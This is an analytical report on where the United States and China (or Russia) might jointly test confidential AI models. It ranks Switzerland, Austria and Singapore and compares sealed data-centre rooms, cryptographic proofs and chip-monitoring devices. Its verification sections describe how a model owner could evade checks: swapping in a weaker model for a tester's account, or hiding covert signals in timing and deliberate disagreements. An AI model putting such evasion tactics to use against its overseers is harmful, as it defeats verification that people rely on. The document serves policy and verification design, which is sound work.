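Switzerland has had neutrality in its constitution since 1848, and other states recognise its neutrality, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Factsheet* (2026) explains that the law of neutrality forbids Switzerland to take part in wars between other states or give the warring parties military support. This ban does not extend to economic sanctions, and Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia after the full-scale invasion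 of Ukraine in 2022.

The campaign group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party wanted to end that practice. Their initiative would have barred sanctions on warring states, except UN sanctions and measures to stop evasion. It would also have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. On 27 September 2026, 70.1 per cent of voters and every canton rejected it (Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026)). Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said afterwards that Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case (Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026)).

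The vote was mostly about Russia, but it matters to China too. The rejected text would have kept Switzerland out of American or European sanctions on China in a war over Taiwan. Under the policy that voters kept, Switzerland could freeze Chinese assets while China's test questions were at a Swiss site. China would be wise to ask for a clause that exempts the site's equipment, staff and payments from any Swiss sanctions. However, Switzerland doesn't automatically adopt EU sanctions. In 2022, the Swiss press reported that the government had decided against adopting those on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

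Switzerland has had a free trade agreement with China in force since 2014, but its military buys American equipment, including F-35 fighter jets, and its economy is exposed to American pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. In November it agreed to cut the tariff to 15 per cent, and Swiss companies were to invest $200 billion in the United States. After this, the Swiss government might find it hard to refuse a quiet American request, and Swiss officials have cooperated with American intelligence before, in the Crypto AG affair.

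In January 2025 the United States published a list of eighteen countries that could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, and Switzerland, Austria and Singapore were not on it. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University told Swissinfo that Washington saw neutral Switzerland as a country that could be equally friendly to China. The US government dropped the rule behind the list four months later. The three countries' exclusion is mildly encouraging for a neutral site, since China would be unlikely to accept a host that Washington regarded as fully on the American side.

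No candidate has a better record than Switzerland of bringing the United States and China together. Geneva hosted their first talks on AI in May 2024 and, a year later, the trade talks that paused the tariff war. In June 2026 Switzerland also offered to host the signing of a possible peace deal between the United States and Iran (Dawn's *Switzerland offers to host signing of US-Iran peace deal* (2026)). But a signing only requires a secure hotel for a few days, and even that security can fail, as it did when spyware was found at hotels that had hosted the Iran nuclear talks.

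Switzerland is spending money to become a centre of AI diplomacy. Digital Watch's *Welcome address* reports that the government approved 269 million francs to strengthen Geneva as a host city. President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva will host the next world AI summit in 2027, and the country wants to use its neutrality to mediate between East and West on AI, according to Swissinfo. A confidential test site would fit its diplomatic ambitions, and Switzerland would put them at risk if it cheated.

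Switzerland has no shortage of skilled people. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich, and Huawei does research there. *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (Zhang, 2026) describes an unusually high density of AI researchers and companies. For China this has a drawback, because many of Switzerland's best engineers work for American firms or have friends who do.

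Switzerland also has more computing power than a test site would need. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano has over 10,000 Nvidia chips. Marcel Salathé of the technical university EPFL told Swissinfo that controlling the whole supply chain would be "completely impossible" for such a small country. That would hardly hinder tests on servers that A and B brought with them, though it would be a serious obstacle if they wanted to train models in Switzerland.

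Swiss plans for new surveillance rules led the Geneva email company Proton to lose confidence in Switzerland as a place for its AI servers, according to Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025). A site authority would have immunity, which Proton lacks, so Proton's decision is weak evidence about how safe a treaty-protected site would be.

### Austria

Austria became neutral to get foreign troops out of the country. In April 1955 its leaders promised the Soviet Union that Austria would practise Swiss-style neutrality, and in May the four occupying powers signed a treaty to leave. On 26 October the Austrian parliament passed the neutrality law, which bans military alliances and foreign bases. The law is part of the constitution, so parliament needs a two-thirds majority to change it.

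Austria joined the EU in 1995 and must apply EU sanctions. It can veto new sanctions but can't lift existing ones on its own. This would ordinarily cause little trouble if the rivals were the United States and China. But if the EU sanctioned the Chinese laboratory whose model was due for testing, Austria might have to freeze that laboratory's property. EU export controls could also complicate a promise to let both teams take their equipment home.

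Austria has the most relevant experience as a host. American and Soviet leaders met in Vienna in 1961 and signed an arms control treaty there in 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO) are still based in the city, and the laboratory at Seibersdorf has handled confidential samples for decades. Both rivals belong to the IAEA and keep staff in Vienna who already work under its rules.

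But a good venue can't make a rival attend. In June 2020 the United States invited China to join its nuclear talks with Russia in Vienna, and China declined. The American envoy posted a photograph of the room with Chinese flags in front of empty chairs, and China mocked it as performance art.

Austria's main weakness has been its espionage law. Section 256 of the criminal code punishes running or supporting a secret intelligence service to Austria's detriment. Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* explains that people who spied from Vienna on the UN or on EU authorities went unpunished. Spying on the IAEA for a foreign government wasn't an offence in itself, though methods such as burglary or hacking could be.

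Austrian politicians have known about the gap since at least 2023, when a motion in parliament proposed adding foreign states and international organisations to section 256, with prison terms of six months to five years (Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Bundesgesetz vom 23. Jänner 1974* (2023)). The law did not change, and in April 2024 the justice minister, Alma Zadić, promised to tighten it after police arrested a former intelligence officer, Egisto Ott, on suspicion of spying for Russia (The Independent's *Austrian minister aims to tighten espionage law*). The justice ministry produced a draft two years later, but the coalition was still discussing it in August 2026, according to News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026).

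The government finally agreed on a bill on 11 November 2026 and sent it out for public consultation. News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026) lists the main changes:

| Conduct | Existing law | The November 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Spying to Austria's detriment | A crime | Up to ten years in prison |
| Spying on EU bodies or international organisations in Austria | Not a crime in itself | Up to five years in prison |
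| Recruiting agents, or letting oneself be recruited | No separate offence | A crime |

The provision on recruitment targets "disposable agents", whom foreign services hire for a single job, such as photographing a building. They often don't know who they are working for. At an evaluation site, an agent might photograph the delivery trucks or note when the engineers arrive. The bill also covers sabotage on behalf of foreign powers, according to the governing Social Democrats (SPÖ, 2026).

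A and B should check whether the bill would protect them. It covers international organisations with their seat in Austria, but a two-state commission without legal personality might not count as one. A and B could ask Austria to name the site authority in the final text or give their commission the status of an organisation.

The gap between Austria and Switzerland is probably smaller for A's weights than for B's questions. Weights are normally a company's trade secret, and in July 2023 Austria's parliament set prison terms of six months to five years for spying on trade secrets on behalf of a foreign country (Taylor Wessing's *Increased protection of business and trade secrets in Austria* (2023)). B's questions belong to a government, so this protection may not apply to them. Switzerland is ahead on the questions because its criminal code punishes military spying on Swiss soil by one foreign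 state against another, which might cover questions about attacks on a power grid.

A tougher law wouldn't let Austria prosecute spies who have diplomatic immunity. In April 2026, Austria asked Russia to lift the immunity of several suspects, and when Russia didn't, Austria later expelled them. That brought the number of Russian embassy staff expelled since the invasion of Ukraine to 14, according to Vindobona's *A Blow to “Antennenwald”*. News.at reports that the present government has also refused 63 entry visas and that the Russian embassy has taken down three antenna installations. NEOS (2026), a liberal party in the coalition, said that Austria had been attractive to foreign intelligence services, especially Russia's, for far too long. Visa refusals are good protection against spies, but A and B would need to make sure that their own engineers weren't refused.

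The Ott case raises a harder question about who would guard the site. Ott worked for the domestic intelligence agency, which Austria later dissolved, and he has stood trial in Vienna on charges that include spying for Russia. He denies them. Whether or not the charges are true, A and B would want to know how far the successor agency has recovered before giving its officers a list of their staff.

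### Singapore

Singapore has no law making it permanently neutral. Its policy is to try to stay on good terms with everyone, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong describes the country as stable, predictable and trusted. The policy has worked well, but a later government could change it without amending the constitution.

A 1990 agreement, extended in 2019 to run until 2035, lets the American military use bases in Singapore. A US Navy logistics command works from the port at Sembawang, and American ships and patrol aircraft visit regularly. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013. Singapore's armed forces also train with China's, though on a much smaller scale than with America's.

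In a war over Taiwan, the United States might want to use Singapore's harbours for its ships, and China might treat Singapore as part of the American war effort. China would therefore have to consider what would happen to a site there. Switzerland and Austria are far from any likely fighting between the United States and China, and their laws require them to stay out of it.

In 2013 Australian newspapers reported that Singapore's intelligence service was helping Australia, one of the NSA's closest partners, tap a major undersea cable between Asia and Europe. China's test team might want to know whether that cooperation continues.

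Singapore's commercial ties are more evenly balanced between the United States and China. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that OpenAI committed 300 million Singapore dollars to the country and announced its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States. Google DeepMind also has a laboratory there, and Tencent and Alibaba use the city as a base for expanding abroad. Engineers who speak both English and Mandarin are easy to find. According to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), both governments are increasingly seeking AI partnerships in Southeast Asia.

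The same position exposes Singapore to both of them. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta that December for $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the sale. Ang quotes a lawyer as saying that regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure" to the technology's Chinese origin. An evaluation site would have China's consent, so the case is only weak evidence about whether China would respect a treaty. But it suggests that A should be wary of any Singaporean contractor with Chinese founders or staff in China.

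American officials' own complaint about Singapore concerns smuggled chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would receive the machines. Prosecutors put the transactions at about $390 million. The servers went on to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said they might contain Nvidia chips. In October 2025, Singapore's police confirmed they were also investigating Megaspeed, a local company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology. American officials suspected it of helping Chinese firms get around export controls, and the company denied breaking the rules.

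These cases would make an American export licence harder to get, but they aren't a strong argument against a site in Singapore. The authorities there brought charges even though they have no general duty to enforce American export rules. Smuggling would also be harder at the site because both rivals would track every server from delivery to shredding.

Of the three, Singapore has the most experience testing AI with other governments. In 2024 it made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute, which has since helped lead joint tests by an international network of such institutes. In one round, teams from several countries compared how two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, behaved in ten languages. They had to agree on the questions and how to score the answers, much as A and B would. But the models' weights were already public and China wasn't in the network,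 so the exercise left out the hardest parts of a confidential evaluation.

In April 2025 Singapore also brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of research priorities for AI safety. It hosted the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and North Korea's leader Kim Jong Un, which it organised within weeks, and a 2015 meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan. Interpol's complex is the closest thing it has to Vienna's nuclear bodies, though Interpol doesn't ask rival states to bring in their most valuable secrets.

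Singapore has many data centres but little land, and it gets nearly all its electricity from imported gas. Between 2019 and 2022 the government paused approvals for new data centres because they used so much power. Singapore could easily power a small test site, but a centre for training both rivals' models would be much harder to fit in.

### Has any government offered or asked?

None of the three governments appears to have offered to host tests of rival states' AI models. The closest idea is in Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026*, where Jovan Kurbalija, a Geneva-based expert on digital diplomacy, suggests that Switzerland might use its reputation for trust to become an "international verifier" that certifies AI systems. He was not describing a government plan.

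The US government doesn't seem to be looking for a host. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed talks with China in September 2026 but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described technical-level discussions with China on AI safeguards as "still a work in progress" and said there was nothing to announce (IANS, 2026, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

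China has proposed an international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, but wants its headquarters in Shanghai. China and the United States discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Their presidents also met only in each other's countries that year. The rivals can evidently talk about AI on each other's soil, and they would need neutral ground only if each started to share something the other could steal.

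Kratsios objects to global control, so the US government would probably accept a two-state commission renting a building in Geneva more readily than a new world body. That favours Switzerland and Austria, whose laws accommodate such commissions more easily than Singapore's do.

Small states have reasons to volunteer. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that almost no evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied, all outside the United States and China, could act on its own findings. They think such countries can't write binding treaties for the leading AI companies on their own but can build the practical machinery around them. An evaluation site would be part of that machinery, and the host wouldn't need any power over the developers.

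### A ranking for the United States and China

The ratings below are judgements about a small test site, with the United States and China as the rivals.

| Criterion | Switzerland | Austria | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Strong: permanent neutrality and its own sanctions policy | Fair: permanent neutrality, but EU sanctions apply | Weak: neutral only by policy |
| Ties to each rival | Fair: no foreign bases and free trade with China, but American jets and past CIA cooperation | Fair: no foreign bases, but follows EU policy on China | Fair: China is the largest trading partner, but the US Navy uses its ports |
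| Record as a host | Strong: held the first US-China AI talks | Strong: decades of confidential nuclear work | Fair: major summits, but little secret technical work |
| Technical capacity | Strong: ample computing power and many AI engineers | Fair: enough for a small site | Strong: many data centres and bilingual engineers |
| AI institutions | Fair: good universities and active diplomacy | Fair: relies partly on EU bodies | Strong: a safety institute that runs joint tests |
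| Exposure to pressure | Fair: vulnerable to American tariffs | Fair: the EU cushions trade threats, but foreign spies are well established | Weak: depends on trade with both rivals and is close to a possible war |

Switzerland ranks first, mainly because it controls its own sanctions and has bound itself to stay out of a war. Austria is second, and would come close to Switzerland if parliament passed the espionage bill and it covered the site authority. Singapore is third. It has advantages in AI testing, but A and B would bring most of these with them.

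China has a reason to doubt all three. A document that Edward Snowden leaked lists Austria and Singapore among 33 governments that the NSA counted as partners outside its closest English-speaking allies. Switzerland isn't on the list, but that proves little, since the CIA secretly owned the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG for decades. A host with no such ties to Washington might suit China better, but the United States probably wouldn't send its best chips and models there.

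The ranking would also change if either rival refused a country. Before comparing laws and power supplies, A and B could each privately give a mediator a list of acceptable hosts, and the mediator could reveal only the countries on both lists. If Singapore were the only match, A and B could still use it, but the treaty's drafters would need to address its weaker legal status.

### If the rival is Russia

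Russia put Switzerland, Austria and Singapore on its list of "unfriendly" countries in March 2022, after all three imposed sanctions on it. None would be an easy choice for a site shared by the United States and Russia, and their ranking as hosts is different for that pair than for other rivals.

| Host | Rank with China | Rank with Russia | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 2 | Russia no longer accepts it as neutral |
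| Austria | 2 | 3 | It can't exempt the site from EU sanctions alone |
| Singapore | 3 | 1 | Its sanctions are narrower, and it can change them itself |

Switzerland's legal neutrality loses most of its benefit as a host because Russia no longer accepts it. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying the country was no longer neutral. The September 2026 vote probably confirmed Russia's view, because it let the Swiss government keep its sanctions. Switzerland could still decide on its own to exempt an evaluation site from those sanctions.

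Austria's position is more awkward. Unless an existing exemption covered the site, all 27 EU governments would have to agree before Russian engineers could take restricted equipment home. The EU and Switzerland have also closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, so a Russian plane carrying an encrypted drive would need special permission to land in either country. In Austria's favour, Russia still takes part in the IAEA's work and has a large diplomatic staff in Vienna, though Austrian police would have good reason to watch that staff closely.

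Singapore restricts exports of computers and electronics to Russia and has sanctioned several Russian banks, but it has kept its airspace open to Russian aircraft and is far from the war in Ukraine. These are modest advantages, and Russia would dislike the American ships in Singapore's harbours as much as China would.

A country outside these three might be a better host. The United Arab Emirates hasn't joined the Western sanctions on Russia, and the United States and Russia exchanged prisoners at an airport in Abu Dhabi in 2022. Swissinfo reports that it will host the world AI summit in 2028. But the Emirates is building giant data centres and wants to become an AI power, so a stolen American model would be worth more to it than to Austria. The Emirates is also on the NSA's list of partners, which would give Russia a reason to worry too.

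## When is a neutral site better than the alternatives?

Whichever country hosts the site, from Switzerland to the Emirates, A has to send a copy of its model there, where it could be stolen. Testing the model at home would avoid that risk. If the model is worth $1 billion and a session abroad carries a 1 per cent chance of theft, A loses an average of $10 million per session.

The United States would also bear more of the risk, although the terms would be reciprocal. Almost all Chinese models are already public, so most of the secret weights at risk would be American. Anyone who proposes a neutral site therefore has to explain what it offers that a test at home can't.

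### A test room in the owner's data centre

The working paper by Cankaya contains the main rival design. Its first principle is that confidential data never leave the owner state's facility, even in encrypted form. The design is mainly for checking what A's data centre has been doing, and works like this:

1. Small devices on the data centre's cables compute a fingerprint of everything that goes in or out. B receives the fingerprints, and A keeps the data.
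2. Later, B picks some fingerprints at random and sends the list to a sealed room in the same data centre, over a fibre that carries light in only one direction.
3. A brings in the data behind those fingerprints, along with the model and the records needed to repeat the computation.
4. At least three computers, each cut off from outside networks, repeat it separately. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. They have as few parts and as little code in common as possible.
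5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes out. If they don't, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.
6. A's equipment re-sends the verdict at a random moment, so that B's computer can't hide a message in the timing. Glass splitters in the cable give both sides a copy, and B can check that A hasn't altered it.

Each side's computer combines a simple machine that the side trusts with fast AI chips that it doesn't. The simple machine gives the chips the task but not the answer that A has declared, so tampered chips can't just copy A's answer.

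For the power-grid test, the room would run B's questions instead of A's past work. Cankaya mentions a standard set of tests as a possible condition for using a model, but the design protects A's secrets, not B's.

Keeping the test at home removes the problems that come with a host. Because the test room isn't in H, H can't spy on it and H's courts can't order anyone to open it. A doesn't need an export licence for its weights, and A and B don't need a chip that they both trust. Nuclear inspectors have tried to build such shared electronics for thirty years, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

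However, B's questions would be less safe than at a neutral site. Every input goes to all three computers, including A's own, which would be in a building that A controls. Cankaya allows practically no leakage from the room to B but tolerates more leakage to A, which already owns the data in his scheme. He thinks engineers can push hidden signals below kilobits per second much more easily than they can eliminate them, but B's questions are small enough to leak within a day even at 1 kilobit per second.

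A would also face a risk, because B's computer would be working on A's weights and could send B one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the other computers. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many such faults they consider normal. A would also have to let B's people in to inspect the cables and watch the room. Like a neutral site, the room can't reveal anything about a data centre that A has never declared.

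Cankaya leaves open where the tester state, B, should send its requests and receive the verdicts. If B does this from its own capital, A controls the first stretch of cable and could drop an unwelcome message. Cankaya asks whether B could have a representative in or near A's data centre, with signed running records that would reveal a missing message. This would shorten the cable but surround B's equipment with A's people. B could use its embassy, but the embassy would depend on A's telephone network.

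A neutral country could act as a witness here without hosting a test or holding anything worth stealing. It could supply the third computer and keep a second copy of the fingerprints, which would be useless to a thief.

### One site in each rival state

A and B could also build identical test sites in both countries, keep each model in its home country and send only the test questions across the border. If A's police delayed B's engineers at the gate, B's police could delay A's engineers in return.

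Under their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors live beside a missile plant, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted until 2001. But the inspectors were there to check what left the plants, and they didn't have to bring their own secrets inside, as AI evaluators might.

This balance of threats depends on both sides having something to lose. The United States can test China's open models at home, so it would have few test questions at a site in China. China would therefore have little to hold against the United States, which would be hosting China's questions. Mirrored sites would suit the two countries better if China kept more of its best models secret. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the time or cost, but two buildings would probably cost about twice as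 much as one.

### Testing over the internet

The simplest option is for A to run the model on its own servers and give B an account. A's weights stay where they are, and B could start within days. But A can read B's questions, and B can't verify which model is answering them.

Comparing the answers with samples from a known model helps only a little. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that such comparisons fail when a company swaps in a different model for 20 per cent of requests or fewer. A could also recognise B's account and always send its requests to a weaker model.

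If A sells access to the model to the public, B can disguise the test. B could buy access through ordinary customers and spread its questions over several weeks, so A would have to find them among millions of others. This protects the questions quite well, unless they describe a flaw so unusual that A's staff would notice. It also makes it harder for A to give B a specially weakened model. But B could test only what customers can reach, with all of A's safeguards in place, and the most dangerous models, like Mythos 5, may not be on general sale.

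### Proofs that need no trusted place

A cryptographic proof makes the location of the machine much less important. First, A publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and computes a proof that the answer came from those weights. B can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

This technology has improved quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the FlashProve system and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another system and compares it with FlashProve. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to prove the results of an auditor's test. These systems measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

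| System | Largest model tested | Time to prove | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, with about 16 billion in use for each token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens on one H100 chip, when it proves 24 such texts together | Yes |
| Sable | About 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one chip | No |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, after about half an hour to commit to the weights | Yes |

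By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the model's answer, though an option checks a whole reply against a looser standard. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times the normal computing. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable.

This need not be prohibitive, because a test is small compared with everything else a model does. Suppose B has a thousand tasks and wants fifty attempts at each, with 4,096 tokens per attempt. At Sable's speed, the 50,000 proofs would take about 54 days on one chip, or one day on 54 chips. At the 6.4 cents per proof that Solberg calculates, they would cost about $3,200. Proofs for a trillion-weight model that uses tools for hours would cost far more, and none of these papers estimates how much.

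The bigger difficulty with Sable is secrecy. Solberg warns that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and this test needs 50,000. A would have to use a system that hides the weights, such as FlashProve.

Even a perfect proof doesn't hide B's questions from A, because A has to run the model on them. A can't train the model for the test once it has committed to the weights, but it would still learn which flaws B knows about, and B could use each question only once. A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one A normally uses.

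The model in the proof may also differ from the model in service. These systems prove a version that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial models use rounded decimals. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. Converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. B could accept that difference in a measure of general skill, but a single changed token may alter the course of a long hacking attempt. Song avoids the conversion by proving random samples of the original calculation, but that system needed 450 seconds of computing for a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At its default settings, the system can also accept a reply when almost half of the computing behind it was wrong.

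Proofs are already more practical for checking A's past work. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-weight model, using a slower system from 2024. If every proof passed, B could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the fleet's requests had broken the rules. In his design, proofs are the backup plan and would replace the sealed room once they are good enough.

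### Devices on cables and chips

Other proposals would add monitoring hardware to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the fingerprinting device for the cables. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has yet tested the full device. In the worst case, A could still hide 40 megabits per second of undeclared results in the ordinary answers of a very large data centre. The device also works only if guards ensure that data has no other way out.

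Other devices would be attached to the AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025, *Part III*) suggest that each rival supply its own security processor and that the chip lock itself if the two disagree. The devices would also need a casing that both rivals trust, or one casing inside another. Inspectors would oversee the factories and take apart perhaps one device in a thousand. If there were a thousand bad devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a single bad device may be enough to steal a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it.

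An 18-month trial of monitoring devices for AI chips is under way in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit the devices to sixteen H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose how to attack the system, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid, which is building the system, says the system won't be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

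These devices would help B confirm which model A really uses. They don't give B anywhere to run its secret questions, so they would have to accompany one of the other options.

### The options side by side

The ratings below are judgements for a secret, leading model and a secret set of questions.

| Option | Risk to A's weights | Risk to B's questions | Confidence that it is the right model | Dependence on a third state |
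|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral site | High: a copy goes abroad | Medium: H and A's team are close to them | Medium, if B can also inspect A's data centre | High |
| Sealed room in A's data centre | Medium: B's computer handles them under A's guard | High: A controls the building | High, if the room also checks A's past work | Low: a third party supplies one computer |
| One site in each rival state | Medium: B's team is close to them | High, unless A fears retaliation | Medium | None |
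| Internet access | Low, though B could imitate the model from its answers | High, unless B can pose as a customer | Low | None |
| Cryptographic proofs | Low, if the proofs hide the weights | High: A has to read them | High for the committed model, but not for what A uses | None |
| Devices in existing data centres | Medium: a bad device could leak them | Doesn't apply, because they don't run the test | High, if the devices resist tampering | Low |

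There are few published figures for time and cost, and some of them are only targets.

| Option | Time to build | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral site | One to six years, according to Scher and Thiergart | No published estimate; two working servers cost about $600,000 |
| Sealed room in A's data centre | Weeks or months, as a target set by Cankaya | Below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1 per cent, also a target |
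| One site in each rival state | No published estimate | No published estimate |
| Internet access | No published estimate; days if A already sells the model | No published estimate; mainly the price of the answers |
| Cryptographic proofs | Prototypes work now; no estimate for a trillion-weight model | About 41 to 95 times the normal computing |
| Devices in existing data centres | 18 months for Lucid's sixteen-chip trial; no estimate for a large data centre | 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, as an illustration by Aarne and Petrie |

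The target for the sealed room and the estimate for the neutral site aren't comparable, though the target looks much better. Cankaya's target is what he thinks governments would accept, while Scher and Thiergart tried to predict how long the work would take. His percentages also cover monitoring a whole data centre. One per cent of the price of 100,000 H100 chips, at about $300,000 per eight-chip server, would be $37.5 million. A and B would need the room only to test one model, which might fit into three server racks.

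For a leading American model, the sealed room is probably the better choice. The United States would care more about protecting its weights than about protecting China's questions, and China would have to decide whether a test on those terms was worth having.

### How supporters of a neutral site can reply

Supporters can point out that A's weights may already be abroad. Microsoft, for instance, has offered OpenAI's models from data centres in Switzerland, which requires having the weights there. A site that holds a readable copy for four days a year might seem a modest addition. This argument is good for models that A already runs overseas but weaker for a model that A keeps at home. A neutral site also differs from Microsoft's data centres because B's engineers would work there.

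A and B can also use the best part of the rival design, its three computers, in H. The computers would work equally well there, so A and B still wouldn't need a jointly trusted chip. Neither state would own the building, whereas in A's data centre, A could cut the power when a test was going badly or seize B's computer if the agreement collapsed.

The number of rooms also matters because, as Cankaya recognises, secrets can leak from each additional evaluation room. If A has twenty data centres, it might prefer one well-guarded shared room to twenty separate ones, and Cankaya leaves that choice open. A could put the shared room in its own territory, though, and would probably want to.

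### Where a neutral site has the edge

A neutral site makes most sense when B's test questions are more sensitive than A's model weights. Suppose A plans to publish a small model in six months, and B wants to test beforehand whether it can attack a power grid. Someone who stole the weights would gain only six months' early access. B's questions could stay dangerous for much longer, so B would have good reason to refuse a test in A's building. The same applies to an older model that A has replaced but never released.

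Samples of A's past work are another good candidate if B only wants to know what people used the model for. The reviewers would need the prompts and answers but not the weights. If 0.1 per cent of all conversations broke the rules, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. At 4,096 tokens per conversation, the sample would be about 50 megabytes of text. A proof could show that each answer came from the declared model. But the conversations would belong to A's customers, so A would have to remove names and check that its privacy laws allowed the transfer.

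If A and B refuse to admit each other's inspectors, a neutral site may be the only place where both teams can watch the same machine. The test would be weaker, because B couldn't enter A's data centre to confirm that A had brought the right model. Inspectors from a country that both accept might take the model's fingerprint there instead. If A sells the model, B could also ask the public version harmless questions and check whether its answers match those of the model at the site, although A could still deceive B some of the time.

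The least risky use of a neutral site is joint work on the tests themselves. A and B could develop questions and scoring rules on published models, with no secret weights in the building. They could also build Cankaya's three-computer room there and let both countries' engineers try to break into it. If somebody succeeded, A and B would lose only some hardware and a published model, and they could fix the fault before installing the room in a data centre with real secrets.
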